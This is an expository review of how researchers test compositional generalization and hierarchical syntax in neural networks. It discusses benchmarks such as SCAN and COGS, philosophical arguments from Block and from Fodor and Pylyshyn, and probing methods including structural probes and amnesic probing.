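The classic example is the formation of English questions. A learner could turn "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The rules give different results only when another auxiliary comes before the main one, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?". The linguist Noam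 Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules, because they all learn the main-clause rule despite rarely hearing sentences that distinguish it from the other.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, gave neural networks the same problem. They trained the networks to copy sentences like the one about zebras that don't dance, but never to turn them into questions. Most networks made other mistakes later in the question, so McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word, which is enough to tell the rules apart. They ran each design 100 times from different random starting points.

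A preference for the main-clause rule could still come from a peculiarity of the task, so they added another task that turns past-tense sentences into the present. The training data don't determine whether the verb in "my zebra by the yaks swam" should become "swims", to agree with its subject, or "swim", to agree with the most recent noun. A network with a general bias towards hierarchy should choose the hierarchical rule on both tasks. The table shows how often some of the networks did so, as median percentages.

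| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2 | 4 |
| Simple recurrent network, content-based attention | 64 | 0 |
| GRU, location-based attention | 78 | 0 |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 5 | 5 |
| GRU, brackets added to the text | 35 | 0 |
| Tree-based GRU, correct trees | 99 | 94 |
| Tree-based GRU, right-branching trees | 5 | 7 |

A GRU is a recurrent network with gates, like an LSTM but simpler. With location-based attention, the decoder chooses which input positions to use without comparing their contents. Neither feature has any obvious connection with syntax, yet together they produced a fairly strong preference for the main-clause rule. The same GRU chose the most recent noun on the tense task. If McCoy and colleagues had run only the question task, the 78% result could easily have looked like evidence of a hierarchical bias. Chance also mattered a great deal, since runs of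 the simple recurrent network in the table ranged from 17% to 90% on questions.

Only the tree-based network that received the correct tree of each sentence followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. The ordered-neurons LSTM, designed to build its own implicit tree, failed on both. The GRU that received the correct tree as brackets in the text and the tree-based network whose trees branched to the right at every word also failed on both. Trees didn't force the network to follow the hierarchical rule, because the tree-based network also learned to move the first auxiliary perfectly when the training data clearly required it.

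McCoy and colleagues infer that human-like generalization in syntax may require tree structure in the architecture, at least for learners that have only text. The evidence is good for the recurrent networks they tested, but they didn't test transformers. Later researchers have trained transformers on the question task and examined their internal computation. McCoy and colleagues' training data were also far poorer than a child's experience, with a vocabulary of 75 words and no intonation or surroundings as clues to the sentence's structure.

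### Why scores change for other reasons

Changes that have nothing to do with composition can raise or lower held-out accuracy by tens of percentage points, so this accuracy does not measure compositional processing alone.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, found that SCAN favours very simple models. Almost every command can be translated phrase by phrase with a little counting, and the decoder doesn't need its previous outputs. They therefore removed the connections that feed those outputs back into the decoder, which raised a GRU's accuracy on the "turn left" split from 59.1% to 90.8%.

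Bastings and colleagues then reversed the task in a new dataset, NACS, where a model had to turn actions back into commands. The previous output matters in this task because the actions for walking and then jumping can become either "walk and jump" or "jump after walk", so a decoder that has produced "walk" must continue with "and". The simplified GRU scored 16.9% on the "turn left" split of NACS, while the ordinary one scored 55.9%. Bastings and colleagues conclude that a model can do well on SCAN without composing in any interesting way. Translating phrase by phrase is still composition, since it builds a whole from its parts, but it requires very little hierarchical structure.

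Patel and colleagues showed that SCAN can also understate what networks can do. In the original "jump" split, the longer training commands contain only three other verbs of the same kind, "walk", "run" and "look". Patel and colleagues added more verbs that follow the same rules, such as "swim" and "clap". They left "jump" in a single one-word example and didn't enlarge the training set or change the test. As the number of verbs grew, the accuracy of ordinary LSTMs and transformers rose from near zero to almost perfect. With 100 verbs in longer commands and ten that occurred only on their own, the best transformer scored 94.5%.

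The networks still struggled when most of the extra verbs appeared in only one or a few commands each. A network may have to learn that verbs form a class before it can treat "jump" as a member, which would explain this result. Consistent with that, the vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as their number grew. Lake and Baroni had acknowledged that the original data might give a network too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. The 1.2% was therefore a poor guide to what these networks can learn, though, unlike people, they needed dozens of verbs to learn a rule for "twice".

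Training details also affect scores. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer less than half the size of Kim and Linzen's on the original COGS. It scored 81.3% on the held-out cases, while Kim and Linzen's scored 35%. Kim and Linzen had stopped training when performance on in-domain data no longer improved. Wu and colleagues continued for 300 passes through the data because earlier work had found that stopping early lowers held-out accuracy. The longer training probably accounts for much of the difference.

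Wu and colleagues then changed the logical forms without changing their meaning. COGS writes each variable as three symbols, "x", "_" and a number, but only the number carries information. Removing the other two raised the transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on one lexical case, where a name seen only on its own in training appears as an object. They suggest that the decoder had learned to write "x" after a comma, because in training "x" follows a comma about ten times as often as "Emma", the most frequent name, does.

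The near-zero scores on the structural cases with deeper nesting seem to come from unfamiliar length as well as unfamiliar depth. More nesting makes a sentence longer, and because COGS numbers variables by position, longer sentences contain numbers that the model never saw in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, which added length but no deeper nesting, and accuracy on the nested cases rose well above the best published results. Kim and Linzen had found that unfamiliar numbers alone caused only 0.5% of the errors on these cases, while 90.3% came from ending the output too early.

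Wu and colleagues question whether it is fair to test models on phrases like "the cake on the table" as subjects. The training data contain such phrases only as objects, so a learner might reasonably conclude that they can't be subjects. As in the question task, two rules are possible and the test marks one of them wrong. Moving some objects to the front of training sentences raised the transformer's score from 0% to 18.6%, and it reached 82.7% after they added phrases with verbs, such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", to the training set. The added phrases gave the model examples of subjects with modifiers, so the improvement isn't only due to a better format.

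The final benchmark, ReCOGS, combines several of these changes but is harder than COGS overall. It replaces the position numbers with random ones, which lowered scores because models had been relying on the numbers matching word order. On modified subjects, the LSTM scores 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%. The original COGS format therefore understated some of the models' abilities and overstated others.

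Because so many things influence the scores, benchmarks may disagree about which model is better. Sun and colleagues ranked six types of model on 18 splits from four datasets, including SCAN and COGS. They compared each pair of rankings with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.22, and only 10 of the 153 pairs passed 0.7, their threshold for strong agreement. When they retrained the same models from different random starting points, the rankings on the same split had an average τ of 0.76, so chance explains only part of the disagreement.

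T5 and BART, both pretrained transformers, scored highest on COGS, at 82.9% and 78.6%, but on SCAN's "jump" split T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4%. Results on splits of datasets written by people correlated more strongly with one another (0.54) than results on splits of artificial datasets did (0.22). The correlation between two splits also depended more on whether they came from the same dataset than on whether they held out the same kind of combination. Six models are too few to trust any single correlation, but the overall pattern is hard to explain if all 18 splits measure one ability.

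### Large pretrained models

All of these tests depend on knowing what was in the model's training data. We can say that "hedgehog" is in a new position only if we know every position it held in training, which is rarely possible for a model trained on much of the web. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest limiting claims of strong systematicity to models that researchers train themselves. T5's pretraining data certainly contained "jump" in many kinds of sentence, so the word was not really held out when T5 was tested on SCAN. BART's failure shows that such exposure doesn't guarantee success. SCAN and COGS have also been public for years, so newer models may have trained on the test items.

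Researchers can instead build new tasks and explain them in the prompt. *COGITAO* (2025) does this with puzzles that combine transformations of a grid, such as shifting a shape upwards and rotating it. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, did reasonably well on familiar combinations and on grids with new sizes or objects, but their accuracy fell sharply on new combinations. They did much better when the prompt named the transformations, as in "rotate90", than when it used arbitrary codes such as "t1", which suggests that they relied on knowledge from training. Even with arbitrary codes, the same transformations, and possibly the same combinations of them, may have appeared in the pretraining data.

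## The argument that test scores cannot show how an answer was reached

One objection to both grammar tests and held-out splits is that a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Critics often conflate two forms of this objection. The first is that a test covers too few inputs, which better tests can address. The second would still apply if someone could test every possible input.

The finite-test form goes as follows.

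1. A behavioural test covers a finite number of inputs.
2. Two functions (complete pairings of inputs with outputs) can agree on all of those inputs and differ on others.
3. A shortcut, meaning a simpler rule that avoids the computation the test was meant to require, may agree with the compositional function on every input in the test.
4. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the model computes the compositional function.

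BLiMP's agreement sentences have this weakness, because a model can solve them all by matching the verb to the first noun. Using sentences like the one about the bankers and the officer removes it.

The same-function form begins from a different fact.

1. A behavioural test records only outputs, or the probabilities of outputs.
2. Two procedures can give the same output for every possible input.
3. One of them can be hierarchical and the other not.
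4. No behavioural test, however long, can therefore show which of them a model uses.

The two ways of doing sums with brackets are an example. Testing a network on more sums won't show which one it uses, and the only direct way to find out is to examine its intermediate steps.

### Which form the critics use

Murty and colleagues use both forms of the argument. They use the finite-test form in their introduction, where they write that benchmark results could be entirely due to "orthogonal properties of the dataset". Their later complaint that behavioural tests are "inherently extrinsic" is the same-function form, because it applies however good the dataset is. They support the point about datasets by citing Patel and colleagues' work on SCAN, which shows that a network can fail a test for reasons unrelated to composition. That work is weaker support for the claim that a network can pass without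 composing.

Simple models that pass the tests give the argument better support. The n-gram models of Kodner and Gupta and the one-line rules of Vázquez Martínez and colleagues agree with a hierarchical rule on the test items but would differ from it elsewhere, so both are examples of the finite-test form of the argument. Vegner and colleagues add an older example from animal psychology. An animal sees a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and has to choose another pair with the same relation, in this case two blue shapes rather than a red one and a blue one. Psychologists took success as a sign that the animal understood "same" and "different". Later experiments showed that some animals were responding to entropy, roughly how varied a set of items is. A same-different rule and an entropy rule give the same answer for pairs but can give different answers for larger sets.

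Vegner and colleagues also argue that a model can behave systematically without systematic representations, by memorising answers or using task-specific tricks. But a model that relied on either would fail on some new input, so these examples establish only the finite-test form of the argument, while the conclusion needs the same-function form. This gap is common in the literature because it is much easier to find a shortcut that fails on some inputs than a non-hierarchical procedure that never fails.

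### Chomsky and Evans

Both forms have precedents in linguistics and philosophy. In 1965 Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. Distraction or limited memory may interfere with performance. Vegner and colleagues treat systematic representations as a competence and systematic behaviour as the performance that ideally results. On this view a poor score is also ambiguous, because noise or limited computing power can hide a competence.

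Chomsky's work on grammars gives an example of the same-function form of the argument. One grammar has the rules S → a S and S → a, and another has the rules S → S a and S → a. Both generate all strings of one or more a's and no others. But the first gives aaa the structure [a [a a]], while the second gives it [[a a] a]. Even a complete list of the acceptable strings would fit both grammars equally well.

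Linguists nevertheless inferred from what people say and understand that people have compositional rules in their heads. Russin and colleagues call this an inference to the best explanation, because the behaviourist psychology of the time had no good account of how people understand new sentences. Behaviourists explained behaviour by learned associations between stimuli and responses. The linguists' inference requires that speakers actually use the rules.

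Philosophers from W. V. O. Quine to Crispin Wright doubted that evidence could show whether speakers use such rules. Evans replied with his toy language of a hundred sentences. He accepted that one could in principle look for compositional structure in the speaker's internal states, but he thought that testing a wider range of behaviour, such as the response to a new name, would be enough. His reply turns a same-function problem into a finite-test problem, because the speaker who composes and the one who memorises respond the same way only to the original hundred sentences.

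### Block's table machine

The best-known version of the argument is about intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine built to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, there are only finitely many conversations the participants could type. Block imagines programmers listing all those in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by deciding how a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, would reply. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

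The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He accepts that Martians with internal processes quite different from people's could be intelligent, and claims only that some processes, such as searching a table, rule intelligence out.

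One published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not the nature of its internal processes. That dispute has little bearing on compositional computation, because hierarchical computation is by definition a kind of internal processing, whereas Block had to argue that intelligence depends on internal processing. Someone who rejects his conclusion about the machine can still accept that the running total isn't hierarchical.

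The table is also a less pure case of the same-function form than the running total, which passes tests of every length. A table built for a one-hour test has no entries for a second hour. Block correctly points out that the programmers could make a table for a test of any given length, but no single table would pass tests of every length.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on representations

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue from systematic abilities to systematic representations. They hold that thought is as systematic as language, and that because thinking something means being in a state that represents it, this systematicity must come from how the representations are built. On their account, the thoughts "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are made of the same parts, and each part contributes roughly the same meaning to both. They add that no other explanation seems available.

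In one of their examples, a system without shared parts would represent "John loves the girl" by three features: John-agent, loves and the-girl-patient. To represent "The girl loves John", it would need two other features, the-girl-agent and John-patient. If each feature is a single unanalysed unit, John-agent is no more closely related to John-patient than to "has a handle". Such a system does not explain why anyone who has one thought should be able to have the other.

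A network could still learn all five features from examples and handle both sentences correctly. A test containing only those sentences couldn't distinguish this network from one with a reusable representation of John. Teaching both networks a new noun as an agent and then testing that noun as a patient would probably distinguish them, as COGS does with "hedgehog". Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't prove that a system with no shared parts could never be systematic on every input. They considered the alternatives they knew of and found them poor explanations.

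They also argued that a network which did behave systematically would merely be implementing a classical symbol system, which stores structured expressions and operates on them. Russin and colleagues report two objections to the overall argument. David Chalmers pointed out that everyone agrees networks can implement classical systems, but these implementations also have the features that supposedly prevent networks from being systematic. The argument would therefore imply that these implementations can't be systematic either. Robert Hadley observed that someone could program a classical system to be unsystematic. Structured representations therefore don't guarantee systematic behaviour, and we can't infer what a particular network does from its type of architecture.

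### Three cases

Vegner and colleagues divide the possible results of a test into three cases. They call a test valid if it requires the level of systematicity it is meant to measure.

The finite-test form of the argument applies when a model behaves systematically on a flawed test. The model might have succeeded through memorisation or a trick, so its success is no evidence of systematic representations. Failure on a flawed test is equally uninformative. For example, when ReCOGS rewrote the COGS formulas without changing their meaning, the scores changed. The remedy in this case is a better test.

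A model may also behave systematically on a valid test. Anyone who accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning may count this as evidence of systematic representations, but Vegner and colleagues think that proof requires examining the representations themselves. A model that passed without systematic representations would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge and be a major theoretical result. The finite-test form of the argument no longer applies here, but the same-function form does. Vegner and colleagues also say that researchers must ensure a task can be solved only with the intended competence. If that competence means a kind of representation, a model that passed would have that representation by definition, but nobody could establish from outputs alone that the test met this standard.

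A model that fails a valid test may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and fail to use them. Psychologists face the same problem with young children, who may know that a hidden object still exists but be too distracted to show it. In a network, one part may represent the input systematically while a later part discards the information. Vegner and colleagues cite a transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained on a task built from recombinable hidden variables. The variables could be decoded from the network's internal activity, but the network didn't use them on unfamiliar combinations and got these wrong. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that received the decoded variables directly.

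Large language models may show the same split. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested twelve models from four families on whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The runner set a new record" implies "The runner set a record", but "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply "The thief was arrested". One Llama 2 model's score fell from 78 to 18 out of 100 after extra training to follow instructions. Probes of the models' hidden states stayed above chance with or without this training. The authors conclude that models encode compositional information that they don't reliably express.

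Some of these tests were probably not valid, though. On another task, which asks questions such as whether a small elephant is a small animal, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33. A model that always gave the same answer would get that score if the two answers were equally common. These models may have had trouble with the format of the question, in which case their failures are weak evidence about composition. The probing also does not show that the models use what they encode, as Dhar and colleagues acknowledge.

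### Replies in defence of behavioural tests

Block's table is far too large to build. Block discusses this objection, using an old estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible.

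Someone making a claim about an actual network can't give that answer, because the network has to fit in a computer. Block reasons the same way about people. Asked how he knows that we don't search tables, he appeals to common sense and to experiments in cognitive psychology, which he says count overwhelmingly against the idea. His argument therefore shows that passing a test doesn't logically guarantee anything about how the answers were reached, but it leaves open how strong the test is as evidence of the process.

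The size of the table is a good reply to the suggestion that a model has memorised everything, but it doesn't fully answer the finite-test form of the argument, because shortcuts need hardly any storage. The first-noun rule, for example, covers infinitely many sentences. It doesn't answer the same-function form either, because the running total is as easy to store as the bracket-first procedure. The reply also fails for small artificial languages such as SCAN. A table could easily hold all of SCAN's commands, so only the held-out split guards against memorisation there.

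A more useful reply is that behaviour includes more than correct answers. Errors can hint at a rule, as they did with Marvin and Linzen's LSTM on relative clauses. The speed of learning is informative too. Vegner and colleagues note that a systematic learner should need training data in proportion to the number of concepts, while the data an unsystematic learner needs should grow exponentially if the grammar allows every combination. If sentences have three slots with ten possible words for each, a learner that composes must learn 30 words, while one that memorises must learn 1,000 sentences. A fourth slot raises these numbers to 40 and 10,000.

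Some networks do poorly by this measure. Vegner and colleagues cite a study of diffusion models, a kind of image generator, in which the training steps needed to learn a new combination grew exponentially with the number of attributes that differed from familiar ones. They also cite work on transformers whose training needs grew faster than linearly on tasks that combined simple algorithms.

This reply is strong against the finite-test form, because errors and learning curves are extra observations that rule out candidates. It also has some force against the same-function form, since the two ways of doing sums should lead to different mistakes when memory is short. But inferring the procedure from the mistakes requires an assumption about what goes wrong inside. If errors increase with the number of open brackets, that points to the bracket-first procedure only if the errors come from losing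 stored numbers. Errors in tracking the signs of a running total could produce a similar pattern. Learning speed is also limited as evidence because it concerns how a network acquired its abilities, and the finished network may work differently from the way it did early in training.

The last reply is that the procedure doesn't matter for many purposes. Someone who wants correct sums has no reason to prefer one of two methods that are always right. The philosopher Michael Dummett, quoted by Block, went further. He wrote that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of the language's theory of meaning as rightly as we credit a person, however different its mechanisms. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, also separates whether networks generalize from how they do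 it. He argues that language is so productive that networks which process it well must generalize effectively, then asks whether they do so by algebraic compositional rules, as people are widely assumed to.

This reply accepts the same-function form of the argument but denies that it matters in practice, which is reasonable for a translator or a calculator. It does not answer the finite-test form, which questions whether the model generalizes. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn extremely well, but when the researchers forced it to take detours, far fewer of its routes were valid, because it had learned streets that don't exist. That fault would matter even to a user who cared only about getting routes. Looking inside a model can reveal such faults before it meets an unusual input, though in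 this case changing the input was enough.

### Where researchers disagree

What test scores can show about compositionality depends on how it is defined. In a 2024 survey discussed by Vegner and colleagues, McCurdy and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing to rate a definition of "compositional behaviour" and a set of statements about how to investigate it. Under their definition, a model behaves compositionally if it tends to give the correct output for an input when it gives correct outputs for the input's parts, as people identify them. For example, a model that can compute 3 − 1 should also be able to compute 8 − (3 − 1).

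Both procedures for sums satisfy this definition, as would a sufficiently large table, so other methods are needed to determine how a model computes its answers. Vegner and colleagues object that the definition also omits the training data, so one can't tell whether a model combined the parts or had already been trained on the whole. The finite-test problem therefore remains even for researchers interested only in behaviour.

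Some generative linguists, who follow Chomsky in treating grammar as a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures, reject the use of language models to study grammar. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model may behave like such a system without being one. They describe language models as probabilistic models of "flattened" strings of words and conclude that linguists can't learn anything about the system from them.

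Bolhuis and colleagues claim that language models don't compute hierarchically. This is a much stronger claim than the same-function form of the argument, which implies only that outputs can't show whether a model does. Receiving strings as input doesn't rule out hierarchical computation, because a program can receive a sum as a string and still solve the innermost bracket first. Their other main evidence is itself behavioural. They cite experiments in which language models learned reversed English as well as they learned normal English, and infer that the models, unlike people, can't tell possible languages from impossible ones. But reversed English still has constituents, so learning it doesn't show that a model doesn't compute hierarchically.

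Bolhuis and colleagues have a stronger case when they argue that models don't learn language as children do. Children pass through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them don't, and they need far less input than models. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, compared with a reported 70 megawatts for one computing centre with 100,000 AI chips. These differences are good reasons to be cautious about using language models to explain how children acquire grammar, but they are irrelevant to whether a trained model combines words in a tree structure.

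## Probes that read syntax from hidden states

Hupkes and colleagues trained probes on a network's hidden states to find out whether it did sums by working out the brackets first or by keeping a running total. Other researchers then used probes to look for whole syntax trees in language models. These probes scored high, and much of the later work has been about what such scores mean.

### Running totals in a recurrent network

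Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs on expressions of one to seven numbers, correcting them only on the final value. Most of the networks also handled unseen expressions of up to nine numbers, although their errors grew with length.

The researchers then worked out what each procedure would store after every symbol. In 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), for example, the bracket-first procedure has a current value of −1 after the 3, while the running total is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. They trained one probe to predict the bracket-first values from the best GRU's hidden states, and another to predict the running totals. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the bracket-first values, and the second probe's had a correlation of 0.95 with the running totals.

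This design can separate procedures that give the same answers because it compares them partway through a sum, when they have different numbers in memory. The probes were also too simple to do the arithmetic themselves. Each prediction was a weighted sum of the 15 numbers in the hidden state, with the same weights for every expression. If the GRU had stored its numbers separately, a probe would have had to add a stored number in some expressions and subtract it in others to get the running total, which fixed weights can't do.

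The running-total probe did very well on left-branching expressions such as ((8 − 3) − 5) − 1 and poorly on right-branching ones such as 8 − (3 − (5 − 1)). But both procedures go through the same values (8, 5, 0, −1) on a fully left-branching expression, so a good fit there doesn't favour either. The evidence for the running total therefore comes from expressions with mixed branching, and Hupkes and colleagues conclude only that the GRU roughly approximates it. The GRU also made much larger errors on right-branching expressions. Those errors alone would have suggested the bracket-first procedure, because it has to store a number for each bracket it opens.

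### The structural probe

English has no agreed list of intermediate values for a probe to look for, but linguists have annotated many sentences with trees. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether distances between a model's word vectors match distances in those trees. They used dependency trees, which link words directly to one another instead of grouping them into constituents. In "John loves Mary", the verb is the root and is linked to each noun. The distance d(i, j) between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "John" and "Mary" are two links apart.

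Hidden states also carry information that has nothing to do with syntax, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix B, which can discard some of it. Training adjusts B until, for words i and j with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

The left side is the squared distance between the two words after multiplication by B. Suppose a model has these hidden states (invented, and far shorter than real ones):

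h(John) = (1, 0, 5), h(loves) = (0, 0, 1), h(Mary) = (0, 1, 5)

The third number might record that "John" and "Mary" are both names. Let B keep the first two numbers and drop the third.

| Pair | Links in tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, loves | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| loves, Mary | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| John, Mary | 2 | 2 | 2 |

To get a tree from the distances, one connects all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. This would link "John" to "Mary" before multiplication by B, but it gives the correct tree afterwards.

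The probe's hypothesis is that a single B works for every sentence, including ones it wasn't trained on. This is much stronger than the claim that each sentence has its own suitable B, which is easy to find. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but left the reason open. A possible reason is that ordinary distances can't exactly represent a verb with three dependents. Each dependent must be at distance 1 from the verb and 2 from the other two, so any two of them would have to be on opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three. Squared distances avoid this problem because the dependents can lie in three perpendicular directions from the verb.

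Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and BERT, a Google transformer that learns to fill in missing words. The gold trees came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text. The table shows the percentage of gold links that the probe recovered and how often a second probe, trained to predict each word's depth in the tree, identified the root.

| Source of the tree | Links | Root |
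|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Same vectors, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Same vectors, through an untrained LSTM | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The most useful baseline is the untrained LSTM, which has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but random weights. The 17-point difference between them must come from ELMo's training on text, which included no parse trees. The trees also take up little of the hidden state, since reducing BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions to 64 or 128 gave results as good as using them all.

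The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains the method and connects it to agreement tests. In four example sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb, BERT-large's vectors for the subject and verb stayed close together after multiplication by the probe's matrix B. Other parts of the trees contained mistakes, such as a link from "the" to a verb.

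The distance probe also can't show which of two linked words depends on the other, or whether a noun is a subject or an object. It therefore gives "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" the same pattern of links, although systematicity is about handling the difference between such sentences. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced a later probe that adds the direction and type of each link.

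### Control tasks

A probe learns from gold trees, so a powerful one might learn to parse by itself and use the hidden states only to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk by giving probes a meaningless control task as well as a real one. For parts of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random. For tree links, they randomly assigned each word to always link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A language model can't have learned these assignments, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

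| Probe on ELMo, layer 1 | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tree links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Tree links, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

A bilinear probe scores a possible link between two words by multiplying their vectors with a weight matrix. For parts of speech, adding a hidden layer to the probe hardly changed its accuracy on the real task but made it much better at memorising. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Researchers can therefore partly answer the objection by using smaller probes.

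Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. A linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer benefit because each word's identity is easier to extract there.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised labels, but not that it did so on the real task. Memorising one label per word isn't enough to draw a tree, because the word that "Mary" links to varies from sentence to sentence. Hewitt and Liang didn't test the structural probe, but its baselines give some evidence against memorisation. The probe recovered only 26.8% of links from ELMo's word vectors without context, and it would have done well on them if it could parse from word identity alone.

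The score still depends on the probe. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with a more traditional parser with the same small set of weights. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 percentage points, but it did worse on another measure. BERT-large's 82.5% therefore doesn't measure how much syntax the model has learned.

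### Nonsense words and distant words

In ordinary text, a probe can often guess the links between words from their meaning, since "dog" and "bark" probably belong together wherever they occur in a sentence. To remove such cues, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced many of the words in a set of test sentences with made-up ones of the same part of speech and form, which left the correct trees unchanged. They used the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with probes trained on normal sentences.

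One probe, trained to produce correct trees directly, recovered 15.4 percentage points fewer links on average, but BERT still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that gives all sentences of the same length the same tree. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than linking each word to the next.

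These results show that the probes relied partly on meaning, but the drop may exaggerate how much. The probes weren't trained on made-up words, and BERT builds its vector for such a word from fragments of spelling. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make no claim about what the models have learned. They say that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they didn't have enough made-up words to do this.

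More recent evidence suggests that distance between words is a bigger problem for these probes than meaning. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, applied the structural and polar probes to BERT-large and two language models with seven billion weights, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. A word's predictability had little effect on whether the probes found its links, but the distance between linked words had a large effect. Placing three words between the subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. For words ten links deep in a tree, the structural probe did no better than raw distances between hidden states.

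Unpredictable real words differ from made-up ones, so this only partly answers the objection about meaning. It also raises a new objection, because a preference for nearby words resembles the nearest-noun rule from agreement tests. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the noun next to the verb often misled the probes. This may be a fault of the probes rather than the models. Nearly half the links in the Penn Treebank join neighbouring words, so a probe trained on ordinary text gains a lot by favouring them.

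### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

Even a perfect probe shows only that a model encodes a property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. Yet for one LSTM, a probe distinguished past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the same network had trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data.

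Much of this information came from the network's initial word vectors, which were pretrained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. They also trained a network to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter c into half the strings at random. Probes could detect the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information.

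To find out whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it from BERT's hidden states and measured how well the model still predicted words. They first trained a linear probe for the property. If the probe relies on a direction w (a vector of length 1), subtracting that direction gives a new hidden state

h′ = h − (w · h)w

Since w · h′ = 0, the probe no longer gets any information from that direction. They then trained a new probe on the altered states, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Removing any direction from a hidden state may do damage, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions.

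The table gives results for BERT-base's last layer, where hidden states have 768 numbers. Without any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
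| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

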